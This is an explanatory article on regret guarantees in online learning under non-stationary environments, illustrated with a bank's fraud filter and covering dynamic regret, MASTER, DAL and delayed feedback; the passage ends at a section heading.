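# Do regret guarantees for changing environments apply to deployed AI systems?

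## What does a regret guarantee for a changing environment promise?

Online learning is the branch of machine learning theory that studies predictors that keep updating while people use them. The algorithm makes a prediction, receives feedback on how good it was, and adjusts before the next case. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of some benchmark on the same cases. A regret guarantee, or regret bound, is a proven upper limit on that difference. Since the late 1990s, researchers have proved such bounds for benchmarks that change over time, which makes these bounds a natural candidate for assurance about an AI system deployed in a changing environment.

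Suppose a bank tests a fraud filter before launch on past payments that it kept out of training, and the filter catches 95 of every 100 frauds. The bank can use this result to give a statistical guarantee for the filter's success rate after launch, with a margin of error, provided the new payments come from the same source as the test payments. Fraudsters have every reason to break that condition. If they notice that the filter misses small purchases at petrol stations, they will make more of them, and the 95% rate will no longer apply. Testing on more old payments wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the old success rate.

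A regret guarantee does not require the future to resemble the past. It covers a procedure for updating the filter and compares that procedure with a benchmark on the payments that actually arrive. Whether this is an improvement depends on the benchmark and on the conditions the theorems assume instead.

### The protocol

The learner (the theorists' word for the updating algorithm) and its environment interact in rounds numbered 1 to $T$, where $T$ is the *horizon*. Each round $t$ runs as follows:

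1. The learner commits to a choice $w_t$ from a fixed set. The choice can be a prediction, an action or the whole list of a model's parameters.
2. The environment produces a loss function $f_t$, which assigns to every allowed choice a number for how badly it would have done this round. The learner suffers $f_t(w_t)$.
3. The learner receives feedback about $f_t$.
4. The learner updates and arrives at $w_{t+1}$.

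The learner has to choose before it sees the loss. *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent* (Zinkevich, 2003) gives the examples of factories and farms, where producers find out what their goods are worth only after making them. *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Lu and Zhou, 2018) lists ad selection and spam filtering among the problems modeled this way. *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning* (Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same set-up.

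The protocol does not require the losses to follow a probability distribution. They can come from a stable source, a drifting one or an opponent, and many of the theorems hold for any sequence of losses.

Step 3 has several important versions, which differ in what the learner sees. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) distinguishes *full feedback*, where the learner sees how every option would have done, from *bandit feedback*, where it sees only the loss of the option it chose. The name comes from the one-armed bandit, because a gambler sees only the payout of the lever he pulled. A fraud filter that flags payments but lets them through gets something close to full feedback, because the bank eventually learns whether each payment was honest and can score every rival filter on it. A filter that blocks payments doesn't, because nobody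 finds out whether a blocked payment was honest. Gradient feedback lies between the two. The learner sees the slope of the loss at the point it chose, so it knows which small change would have helped.

### Benchmarks that stand still and benchmarks that move

The oldest benchmark is the best single choice in hindsight. *Static regret* is the gap to it:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) \;-\; \min_{u} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u)$$

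The benchmark $u$ is also called the *comparator*, and the set from which one may draw it is the *comparison class*. *Dynamic regret* lets the comparator change every round, so that it becomes a sequence $u_1, \dots, u_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\, f_t(w_t) - f_t(u_t) \,\big]$$

*Tracking regret* sits between them. It is dynamic regret against the best sequence that switches at most $S$ times:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(w_t) \;-\; \min_{\text{at most } S \text{ switches}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(u_t)$$

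A related quantity, adaptive regret, is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds.

We can compute the main ones by hand for five weeks of the fraud filter. Suppose the bank has two detection rules, one for stolen card numbers and one for hijacked accounts. Each week it sets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1, where 0 means relying only on the card rule and 1 means relying only on the account rule. The fraudsters use one tactic each week, so the right weight $b_t$ is 0 in a card week and 1 in an account week. The loss is the distance between the two weights: $f_t(w) = |w - b_t|$. The tactics over the five weeks are card, card, account, account, card. The learner starts at 0.5 because it has no reason to favor either rule. After each week, it moves its weight by 0.5 towards the value that would have been right, unless it is already there.

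| Week | Right weight | Learner's weight | Learner's loss | Loss of best fixed weight (always 0) | Loss of best sequence with one switch (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) | Loss of best free sequence (0, 0, 1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

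The learner's loss is 3 in each case, but its regret depends on the comparator. The static regret is 3 − 2 = 1, the tracking regret against one switch is 3 − 1 = 2, and the dynamic regret against the free sequence is 3 − 0 = 3.

Over a long horizon, whether a regret guarantee is worth having can depend on its benchmark. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, give an example in which the loss is $w^2$ in the first half and $w^2 - 2w$ in the second. The best choice is 0 before the change and 1 after it. The best fixed choice is 0.5, which is suboptimal in every round and trails the moving benchmark by $T/4$ in total. A learner with no static regret could therefore lose 0.25 per round to a benchmark that moved only once, however long the horizon. *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (2022) criticizes static regret because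 it "incentivizes static behavior" in a changing environment.

Zhang and colleagues point out that the best choice in each round is the wrong standard of comparison when the environment is stable and the losses are random samples from it. If each round is one payment, the best filter for that round is whichever one happens to be right about that payment, and a learner that tries to match it is fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues prefer bounds that hold for every comparator sequence at once. In the five weeks above, a comparator that never moves has loss 2, one that moves once has loss 1, and one that moves twice has loss 0. The learner's loss is at most the loss of any of these plus a term that grows with the comparator's movement, so the lowest of these totals is the tightest limit.

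### Why there has to be a surcharge

Suppose the fraudsters toss a fair coin every week to pick their tactic. If the learner's weight is $w$, its loss is $w$ in a card week and $1 - w$ in an account week. These average to one half for any $w$, so its expected loss after $T$ weeks is $T/2$. The sequence that follows the coin in hindsight has a loss of zero, so the expected dynamic regret is $T/2$ for every algorithm. More data or a bigger model would not change this, because the past tosses contain no information about the next one.

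Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Dynamic Regret for Non-degenerate Functions*, treat the impossibility as common knowledge in the field: in the worst case no algorithm achieves dynamic regret that is *sublinear*, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$. Sublinear regret is what one is after, since it makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero. The way out is to let the bound depend on how much the world, or the comparator, moves. Researchers use three measures for this:

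- The number of switches $S$ counts the rounds in which the comparator differs from the round before.
- The *path length* is the total distance the comparator travels: $P_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$.
- The *variation budget* $V_T$ adds up the change in the loss functions themselves, taking each time the choice for which the change is largest: $V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_{w} |f_t(w) - f_{t-1}(w)|$. Strictly, Besbes and colleagues use the term for a ceiling on this sum.

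In the five-week example, the free comparator switches after week 2 and after week 4, moving a distance of 1 each time, so $S = 2$ and $P_T = 2$. The loss functions change at the same two moments, each time by at most 1 (at $w = 0$, for instance, the loss goes from 0 to 1), so $V_T = 2$.

The agreement is a coincidence of this example. If every loss were divided by ten, $V_T$ would drop to 0.2, but the comparator would still travel a distance of 2. If fraud instead became more costly from week 4 on, adding 1 to the loss of every weight, $V_T$ would rise to 3 without affecting the best weights. Wei and colleagues note that when two options are nearly tied, the best one can change all the time although the losses hardly move. In that case, $S$ is huge and $V_T$ is small. No single measure is the right one, and a bound stated in one measure doesn't always translate into a bound in another.

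The size of $V_T$ also depends on what $f_t$ stands for. If $f_t$ is the loss on a single payment, it varies from one payment to the next because some are fraudulent and most aren't, so $V_T$ is very large even when the environment is stable. Besbes and colleagues avoid this by defining $f_t$ as the underlying average loss, which the learner observes only with noise. Averaging the loss over a batch of cases has a similar effect.

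The coin-tossing fraudsters change tactics in about half of all weeks, so $V_T$ is about $T/2$ and grows in proportion to the horizon $T$. Besbes and colleagues prove that every algorithm's worst-case regret then grows in proportion to $T$ too, but that there are algorithms whose average regret approaches zero if $V_T$ grows more slowly than $T$.

### The classical bounds

The earliest of these results concerns *experts*, which can be any sources of predictions, such as human advisers, rules or trained models. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) compares the learner with the best way to divide the sequence of rounds into segments and assign one of $n$ experts to each. With $S$ switches between experts over $T$ rounds, the learner's extra loss is at most $S \log n + S \log (T/S)$, up to a constant factor that depends on the loss function. This is roughly the number of bits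 needed to record which expert is assigned to each segment and where the segments begin. When the loss per round is at most one, another version of the bound replaces $T$ with the total loss of the best segmentation, so the bound no longer depends on the length of the sequence.

Their best-known algorithm is fixed share, which Koolen and van Erven (2010) describe in *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share*. The algorithm keeps a weight for each expert and predicts with the weighted mixture. After each outcome it cuts the weights of the experts that did badly, as in ordinary Bayesian updating. Then it takes a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and spreads it evenly over all $n$ experts. Without that last step, an expert that had been wrong for a year would have a weight so close to zero that it would take a very long time to recover once it started predicting well.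 The step keeps each expert's share of the total weight at $\alpha/n$ or more, so the mixture can shift to a neglected expert within a few rounds.

There is a catch when the experts are themselves learning models. Koolen and van Erven ask whether such an expert should learn from all the data or only from its own segment, and the standard guarantee is for experts that learn from everything. On artificial data made of ten segments with different trends, experts that had learned from the wrong segments did so much worse that the curves needed a logarithmic scale to fit on one plot. The obvious repair is to start a fresh copy of every expert at every possible switching point, which raises the running time from linear in the number of rounds to quadratic. (They find a way round this for one family of models.)

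For models with continuous parameters the basic method is online gradient descent, which Zinkevich analysed. After each round the learner takes a step downhill on the loss it has just seen, and if the step leads outside the allowed set it goes back to the nearest allowed point:

$$w_{t+1} = \Pi\left( w_t - \eta \nabla f_t(w_t) \right)$$

Here $\nabla f_t(w_t)$ is the slope, $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ maps a point back to the allowed set. The learner in the five-week example used this update with $\eta = 0.5$. With a step size of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the dynamic regret against any comparator sequence is at most of order $\sqrt{T}(1 + P_T)$.

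Zhang and colleagues showed in 2018 that no algorithm can beat the order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ in the worst case, and that their method, Ader, reaches it. The step size is hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how far the comparator will move. Small steps work better when it moves little, because they average out noise, and large steps work better when it moves far. Ader runs several copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with twice the step size of the one before, and weights them by their past losses, as one would weight experts. The number of copies grows only with the logarithm of $T$, and the paper's formula gives eleven copies for a million rounds.

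Besbes and colleagues use $V_T$ instead, and their even simpler algorithm runs a learner with small static regret and periodically restarts it from scratch. Frequent restarts keep the learner current but waste data, while rare restarts use more of the data but let the learner fall out of date. The best interval depends on $V_T$, which the user has to supply. The resulting regret is of order $V_T^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, the best possible for convex losses when the learner sees the slope with random error. They call the increase in regret over a stable environment the "price of non-stationarity". Even if $V_T$ stays constant however long the horizon, the order of the regret rises from $\sqrt{T}$ to $T^{2/3}$.

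| Result | Losses | Feedback | Measure of drift | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbster and Warmuth | Suitable losses on experts' predictions, e.g. logarithmic | Full | $S$ | $S \log n + S \log(T/S)$ |
| Zinkevich | Convex, bounded slope | Exact slope at the chosen point | $P_T$ | $\sqrt{T}(1+P_T)$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Convex, bounded slope | Loss function revealed; an improved version needs one slope per round | $P_T$ | $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$ |
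| Besbes and colleagues | Convex, bounded slope | Noisy slope | $V_T$ | $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ |
| Besbes and colleagues | Strongly convex, bounded slope | Noisy slope | $V_T$ | $\sqrt{V_T T}$ |

A *convex* loss is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph. A learner that keeps moving downhill therefore can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. A *strongly convex* loss also curves upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, which makes the lowest point easier to find.

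None of the rows covers bandit feedback, under which regret is higher. Wei and colleagues show this even when the losses have no random noise and their distribution changes only once. A learner with full feedback can then keep its regret below a constant, however long the horizon, but a bandit learner can't avoid regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ because it has to keep trying options that look inferior in case one has improved.

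### Three kinds of drift

Practitioners usually talk about *drift*, a change over time in the distribution of the data, rather than path length. They classify drift by which part of the distribution changes. Here $z$ is an input, such as the details of a payment, and $y$ is the correct answer (fraudulent or honest).

*Covariate shift* is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(z)$, while the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid z)$, stays the same. For example, if the bank opens branches in a new country, more payments come from abroad, but a payment with given details is as likely to be fraudulent as before.

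*Label shift* is a change in the class frequencies, $p(y)$, while what each class looks like, $p(z \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, fraud might triple before the holidays while fraudulent payments look the same as before. The right response to an ambiguous payment still changes, because the payment is more likely to be fraud when fraud is more common.

*Concept drift* is a change in the relation between input and answer, $p(y \mid z)$, where the same details come to mean something else. Small petrol-station purchases used to be innocent and now they are card thieves testing stolen numbers. (Label shift alters $p(y \mid z)$ too, as a side effect, so the categories overlap unless one keeps the term for changes in meaning.)

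The theorems don't use this classification, because they depend only on the loss functions. A covariate shift doesn't change the comparator if one model in the class is right on both the old and new inputs. If no model is right on all of them, the best model can change as the inputs do, and the same shift then adds to $P_T$.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, distinguish drift that would have happened anyway from drift caused by the learner's own decisions. Their examples of the second kind include people who alter their attributes to get a favourable label from a classifier, and loan decisions that change applicants' credit scores. Fraudsters who study a filter to get around it also belong to the second kind.

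### What the theorems take for granted

The learner receives feedback on round $t$ before it chooses in round $t+1$. But cardholders may take weeks to dispute a payment, and the filter screens more payments in the meantime.

Low regret means good performance only if the benchmark itself performs well. Regret is the difference between the learner's loss and the benchmark's, so if every filter in the comparison class misses a new kind of fraud, a learner with zero regret may miss it too.

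The losses have to be tractable, which usually means that they are convex and that their slope and the size of the allowed set are limited. Often the learner has to know those limits. The algorithms of Zhao and colleagues work without either limit being given in advance, but the losses must still be convex and smooth. When losses aren't convex, the regret measure tends to change too. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) replaces ordinary regret with a measure based on stationarity, which is roughly whether small adjustments could still reduce the loss. It still assumes that the average variation per round goes to zero.

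The losses must not react to the learner. Many of the proofs still hold when an opponent picks each loss after watching everything the learner has done, but the inequality compares the learner and the benchmark only on the losses that actually occurred. If the bank had run the benchmark filter from the start, the fraudsters would have adapted to that filter and sent different payments. A different quantity, policy regret, accounts for their reaction.

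Finally, the drift has to be limited. The restarting method of Besbes and colleagues requires a figure for $V_T$ before the first round. Ader improves on this by not requiring a figure for $P_T$, but its bound still depends on $P_T$. If a bank doesn't know how often its fraudsters will change tactics, the bound is still valid, but the bank can't calculate its value.

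## How strong is the guarantee once numbers are put in?

If the bank does know how often its fraudsters will change tactics, the gradient descent bound becomes a number. The derivation is short and shows where each part of that number comes from.

### The gradient descent bound

Let $D$ be the largest distance between two allowed choices, $G$ the steepest slope that any loss can have, and $g_t = \nabla f_t(w_t)$ the slope that the learner sees in round $t$. One gradient step changes the learner's squared distance to the comparator as follows:

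$$\lVert w_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert w_t - u_t \rVert^2 - 2\eta\, g_t \cdot (w_t - u_t) + \eta^2 G^2$$

This holds even when the step leads outside the allowed set, because going back to the nearest allowed point only brings the learner closer to a comparator inside the set. A convex loss never dips below its tangent, so the regret in round $t$ is at most $g_t \cdot (w_t - u_t)$. Putting that in and rearranging gives

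$$f_t(w_t) - f_t(u_t) \;\le\; \frac{\lVert w_t - u_t \rVert^2 - \lVert w_{t+1} - u_t \rVert^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

So if the learner does much worse than the comparator in some round, its next step takes it closer to the comparator.

Now add up all the rounds. If the comparator stands still, every distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the initial one survives, which is at most $D^2$. A moving comparator spoils the cancellation. When it goes from $u_{t-1}$ to $u_t$, the learner's squared distance to it can jump by up to $2D \lVert u_t - u_{t-1} \rVert$, and over the whole horizon these jumps come to at most $2D P_T$. Therefore

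$$\text{dynamic regret} \;\le\; \frac{D^2 + 2D P_T}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta G^2 T}{2}$$

A larger step size shrinks the left-hand term, because the learner catches up sooner, but it inflates the right-hand term, because the learner overreacts to each single loss. The two terms are equal at $\eta = \sqrt{D^2 + 2DP_T}\,/\,(G\sqrt{T})$, and the bound becomes

$$G\sqrt{T\,(D^2 + 2D P_T)}$$

Zhang and colleagues proved a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm, and this guarantee matches it up to a constant factor. A better algorithm could therefore improve the worst-case guarantee by at most that factor.

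This example uses $T = 10{,}000$ and $D = G = 1$, so no choice can be worse than another by more than 1 in a single round.

| Path length $P_T$ | Average movement per round | Bound on total regret | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 458 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,473 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 14,142 | 1.41 (vacuous) |

With a path length of 10, the guarantee is somewhat informative, but it has to be judged against the benchmark's own loss. If the benchmark averages a loss of 0.05, the learner can average almost twice that without violating the bound.

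With a path length of 1,000, gradient descent's guarantee is only slightly better than that of a learner that ignores all feedback. Suppose the choice is a weight between 0 and 1, as in the five-week fraud example. A learner that always sets its weight to 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from the comparator, so its average regret can't exceed 0.5. Gradient descent with the ideal step size has a guarantee of 0.45. From a path length of about 5,000, its bound is vacuous, meaning it is no smaller than the worst possible regret. Late feedback would raise gradient descent's bound at any path length.

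The bounds in the table also require a step size tuned to the path length. If the bank tunes the step size for a path length of 10 and the comparator's path length is 1,000, the bound on average regret is 2.2 instead of 0.45. The opposite mistake raises the bound by less, from 0.046 to 0.23.

Ader avoids both mistakes by running copies of gradient descent in parallel, and it needs eight copies for 10,000 rounds. The step size doubles from one copy to the next, so one copy is within a factor of two of the ideal step size whatever the path length, and being off by a factor of two raises the bound by at most 25%. Combining the copies adds about 0.01 to the average regret, by the standard bound for combining experts. The bank therefore needs $P_T$ only to know how strong the guarantee is, and estimating $P_T$ from data is a separate problem.

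### Drift that never stops

Suppose the comparator moves by $\delta$ in every round, and turns back whenever it reaches the edge of the allowed set. The path length is then $\delta(T-1)$, and the bound on average regret is

$$G\sqrt{\frac{D^2}{T} + 2D\delta\,\frac{T-1}{T}} \;\longrightarrow\; G\sqrt{2D\delta}$$

As $T$ grows, this bound tends to a positive number rather than zero, because old data become outdated as fast as new data arrive. With $D = G = 1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the limit is about 0.045. The bound is already at 0.046 after 10,000 rounds, so running the system a hundred times longer would barely lower it.

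Because the limit scales with the square root of drift, drift must fall to a quarter to halve the limit. If the world changes at the same daily pace for two services, the one with four times as many requests per day has a quarter of the drift per request, and so half the limit, provided that it gets feedback on every request.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, conclude that regret can be sublinear under gradual drift only if the drift slows to zero fast enough. Abrupt changes needn't get smaller, but they must become rarer. If the comparator's movement in round $t$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, the path length grows like $\sqrt{T}$ and the average bound falls like $T^{-1/4}$. But fraudsters have no reason to slow down. If they change tactics once a month indefinitely, the path length grows in proportion to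 $T$ and the average bound levels off.

Predictable drift is a partial exception. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (2020) describes an existing version of Ader for cases where a model of the movement is available. The path length then counts only the comparator's departures from the model's forecast, so a well-known seasonal pattern adds little to the regret bound.

The bound can still be useful under steady drift, since an average regret of 0.045 may be acceptable for a spam filter. But for a system that will face drift for as long as it runs, the relevant criterion is the numerical bound on average regret, not whether regret is sublinear.

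### MASTER and its thresholds

The regret bound is much harder to bring down under bandit feedback. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies options described by vectors of $d$ features, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of the features. The weights drift, and $P_T$ is the total distance they travel. If the learner knows $P_T$ and every feature vector has length at most 1, the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T} + d^{5/6}\, T^{2/3} P_T^{1/3}$. For ten features, 10,000 rounds and a path length of 10, this is about 7,800 before constants and logarithmic factors, or 0.78 per round on rewards between 0 and 1. The comparison with 0.046 above is loose because the two path lengths measure different things. If the learner doesn't know $P_T$, the usual remedy adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$, or another 0.1 per round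 in this example.

In 2021, Wei and Luo published MASTER, a method that avoids this extra term. MASTER is a wrapper that takes an ordinary algorithm for bandits or reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), designed for a stable environment, and adds machinery for detecting changes and starting over. Wei and Luo's theorem gives it regret of the best possible order without advance knowledge of the drift. No other method did this for so many kinds of problem, and MASTER became the reference point for the field. Gerogiannis and colleagues then calculated what the theorem guarantees at a given horizon.

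MASTER works in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. In each block it runs one copy of the base algorithm for the full length and schedules further copies at random on shorter stretches. At any moment the shortest scheduled copy makes the choices while the others pause. The long copies exploit what they have learned, and because the short ones start with no data, they may try an option that a long copy stopped choosing long ago. Each copy also outputs an optimistic estimate of the best reward available.

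Two tests decide when to restart:

- Test 1 looks for improvement. When a copy finishes, MASTER compares the average reward it earned with the lowest estimate so far in the block. If the copy earned far more than that, some option must have got better.
- Test 2 looks for deterioration. After every round, MASTER compares the average estimate since the start of the block with the average reward since then. If the rewards fall far short, something must have got worse.

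How much counts as "far" depends on the thresholds. For a copy that ran for $n$ rounds, the threshold of Test 1 is

$$54\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln(T/\epsilon)\,\rho(n)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the allowed probability of error and $\rho(n)$ is roughly the base algorithm's average regret after $n$ rounds, which Wei and Luo assume to be at least $1/\sqrt{n}$. Test 2 has 18 in place of 54, and $n$ counts the rounds since the block began.

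Rewards and estimates both lie between 0 and 1, so the differences that the tests measure can't exceed 1. With $T = 100{,}000$, the most favourable values of $\epsilon$ and $\rho$ put the threshold at about 35 for Test 1 and about 12 for Test 2, so no change in the environment, however large, can trigger either test. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the horizon has to be at least 1.24 billion rounds before the detection mechanism can work. That figure is for Test 1. The same arithmetic gives roughly 80 million for Test 2, whose threshold is a third as high. Both figures are best cases. With the $\rho$ that Wei and Luo propose for a choice between two options, the minimum rises to 143 billion, and if the differences span only a tenth of the possible range, it is around 313 billion even with the most favourable $\rho$.

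The regret bound is weaker still. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that it is at least

$$24\,(\log_2 T + 1)\,\ln T\,(1 + 15 \ln T)\,\sqrt{T}$$

Regret cannot exceed $T$ when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is vacuous up to $T = 4 \times 10^{14}$, where it is still larger than $T$. At 100,000 rounds, it allows an average regret of about 2,700 per round, although the maximum possible is 1. The bound is still of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, consistent with the theorem, but the factor in front of $\sqrt{T}$ is about 20 million when the bound first drops below $T$. The bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after around $10^{17}$ rounds.

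The request rate of a deployed system gives a sense of how long these horizons are. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that this model handles over 400 million requests a day. If every request were a round, 1.24 billion rounds would take about 3 days, and $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds about 2,700 years. This is only an illustration, since Cursor trains its model by a different method and doesn't update it after every request. Rolling out a new version and collecting data takes one and a half to two hours. If each version counted as one round, even 1.24 billion rounds would take more than 200,000 years.

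Algorithms often do much better than their bounds, so a vacuous bound doesn't show that an algorithm is bad. But MASTER's thresholds for detecting changes are part of the algorithm, so they directly affect how it performs. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran MASTER on simulated problems with five options and horizons of up to 100,000 rounds, 4,000 times per setting. In the results they report for 100,000 rounds, MASTER didn't declare a single change in any setting, even when there were thousands. Its regret was close to that of a crude algorithm that has a 5% chance in every round of discarding everything it has learned.

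Methods with a purpose-built statistical change detector did better. On a problem with ten changes, each moving some of the options by 0.1 to 0.4, one such method, GLRklUCB, declared 8.3 changes on average. On a harder problem, where the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05, it declared only 1.2 out of ten. This is roughly as expected, because smaller shifts take more rounds to detect. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (2025) puts the number of rounds needed to reliably detect a shift of size $\Delta$ among $k$ groups of options at about $k/\Delta^2$. With five options, that is 2,000 rounds for a shift of 0.05 and 200,000 for a shift of 0.005, but ten evenly spaced changes leave only about 9,000 rounds for each. Missing a small change also adds little regret per round, so it isn't always a failure.

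Lowering MASTER's thresholds far enough by hand would make its tests trigger, but Wei and Luo's proof relies on the original thresholds, so it wouldn't cover the modified version.

### What has replaced it

The proof may have a more basic problem. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) report an error in one of its central lemmas. The lemma needs the probability that MASTER has scheduled a copy at a particular moment, given that the current block is still running, but Wei and Luo use the original scheduling probability. The two differ because the copies feed the tests that end a block, so whether the block is still running depends partly on which copies MASTER scheduled. Gerogiannis and colleagues call the bound invalid in the main text, but in the appendix they say only that the error "could" invalidate it unless someone finds a completely different proof.

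The researchers making this claim also wrote the 2024 critique and are now proposing replacements for MASTER. Their argument about conditioning looks sound, but no reply from Wei and Luo and no independent check seems to have been published. In July 2026, Hu and colleagues still described MASTER as near-optimal.

*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest form of DAL, the replacement for bandit problems. *DARLING* is its counterpart for reinforcement learning. DAL also wraps an ordinary algorithm, but it checks for changes directly. At regular intervals it makes the learner try each of a small set of options, feeds the results to a change detector, and restarts the learner if the detector finds that an average has shifted. DAL works without being given the number or size of the changes, but its guarantee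 holds only if every change is large enough to detect and the changes are far enough apart.

In simulations with 50,000 rounds, DAL had lower regret than its competitors across nine kinds of bandit problem, and Gerogiannis and colleagues also report gains on nine real datasets. Results were more mixed under gradual drift, where they compared DAL with WeightUCB, a method that continuously discounts old data and that here received the true amount of drift as an input. When the drift was slowest, WeightUCB had 3.4 times DAL's regret on one type of problem and 7.3 times on another. With faster drift, WeightUCB had lower regret than DAL on two of the three types. This makes sense, because restarting helps when the environment stays stable long enough to relearn, which it doesn't do under fast drift.

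DAL's theorem is also hard to apply at practical horizons. With 50,000 rounds and ten options to monitor, its formula for scheduling forced trials gives a cycle of about 166,000 rounds (taking natural logarithms), more than three times the length of the experiment. The theorem also requires the environment to stay stable for at least one full cycle before the first change, which can't happen in an experiment shorter than the cycle. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't enforce the spacing condition in their tests. When the number of options is finite, the version they tested also monitors the learner's ordinary choices, which often reveals a change before a forced cycle is complete. DAL does seem to work much better than MASTER at realistic horizons, but the evidence comes from experiments that the theorem doesn't cover.

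### A benchmark that nobody could match

*A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) argues that even a correct and tight figure for dynamic regret can be misleading. Even the best possible decision-maker can have dynamic regret that grows in proportion to $T$, as in the example of the coin-tossing fraudsters.

The example has two options. The first pays 1 with a probability of 0.8 in every round. The second pays 1 after a coin lands heads and nothing after tails. In the extreme case, the coin is tossed again before every round. Nobody can predict the toss, so the second option is worth 0.5 on average, and the best policy is always to take the first, which earns an average of $0.8T$ over $T$ rounds. The benchmark in dynamic regret, however, is calculated with knowledge of each toss. It takes the second option after heads and the first after tails, which earns an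 average of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ per round. The optimal policy therefore has a dynamic regret of $0.1T$. If there is a small probability that the coin is left as it was between rounds, the regret is close to $0.1T$.

One can also describe the same game without a coin, as a choice between an option that pays with probability 0.8 and one that pays with probability 0.5. Under this description nothing changes and the optimal policy has no regret, even though the payouts and decisions are the same in both versions. So a deployed system may show high dynamic regret because it learns badly or because the benchmark had information that no system could have had.

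Going back to static regret wouldn't help, because a learner can match the best fixed option and still be far from optimal when the environment changes.

One way to strengthen the guarantee is to count only the changes that affect which option is best. Most bounds for bandits grow with the number of times any reward changes. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, call this pessimistic, because a bad option that changes and remains bad shouldn't affect a good learner. Their algorithm, ArmSwitch, keeps a list of options that could still be the best and chooses among them at random. It drops an option once the data show that another was better at some point, and occasionally retries dropped options in case one has improved. When the list is empty, the best option must have changed, and the algorithm starts again. With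 $K$ options over $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $\sqrt{KT(S+1)}$ up to logarithms, where $S$ counts only the rounds in which a different option becomes the best. The algorithm doesn't need $S$ as an input.

Counting only changes of the best option, instead of every change in the rewards, can make the guarantee much stronger. Suppose there are five options and 100,000 rounds, and the rewards change 1,000 times but the best option changes only nine times. The bound on average regret per round is about 0.22 if every change counts and about 0.022 if only changes of the best option count. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, and MASTER's guarantee stopped being useful once those were included.

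It doesn't help with the coin, though. There the best option changes in about half of all rounds, so $S$ is about $T/2$ and the formula gives $T$, a vacuous bound. Suk and Kpotufe, who independently obtained a similar result in 2022, count a change as significant only when every option has fallen behind the moving benchmark by more than about $\sqrt{Kn}$ over some stretch of $n$ rounds. A learner in a stable environment would lose about that much anyway. In the coin game, the reliable option falls behind by 0.1 per round on average, so it takes about 200 rounds to reach that threshold. This gives $T/200$ significant changes and a bound of order $\sqrt{2 \cdot T \cdot T/200} = 0.1T$. That is still linear in $T$, but it equals the regret of even the optimal policy.

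With full feedback, it is simpler to compare the learner with the policy of always taking the reliable option. The gradient descent and Ader bounds allow this comparison because they hold for every comparator sequence. The policy has a path length of zero, and a learner that does nearly as well is nearly optimal.

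## What happens when feedback comes late?

The bounds so far assume prompt feedback. When cardholders take weeks to dispute a payment, the bank updates its filter on old outcomes. If the fraudsters have changed tactics in the meantime, the update moves the filter towards a setting that suited their old tactics.

The five-week example shows this. If feedback on each week arrives one week later than before, the learner still relies entirely on the card rule in week 4, the second week of account fraud. It shifts towards the account rule in week 5, just as the fraudsters return to cards. Its total loss rises from 3 to 3.5.

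Learning can become impossible when feedback is delayed and the environment keeps changing. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) describes an environment that changes abruptly every $d$ rounds while feedback also takes $d$ rounds, so every outcome is out of date by the time it arrives.

### Gradient descent with old slopes

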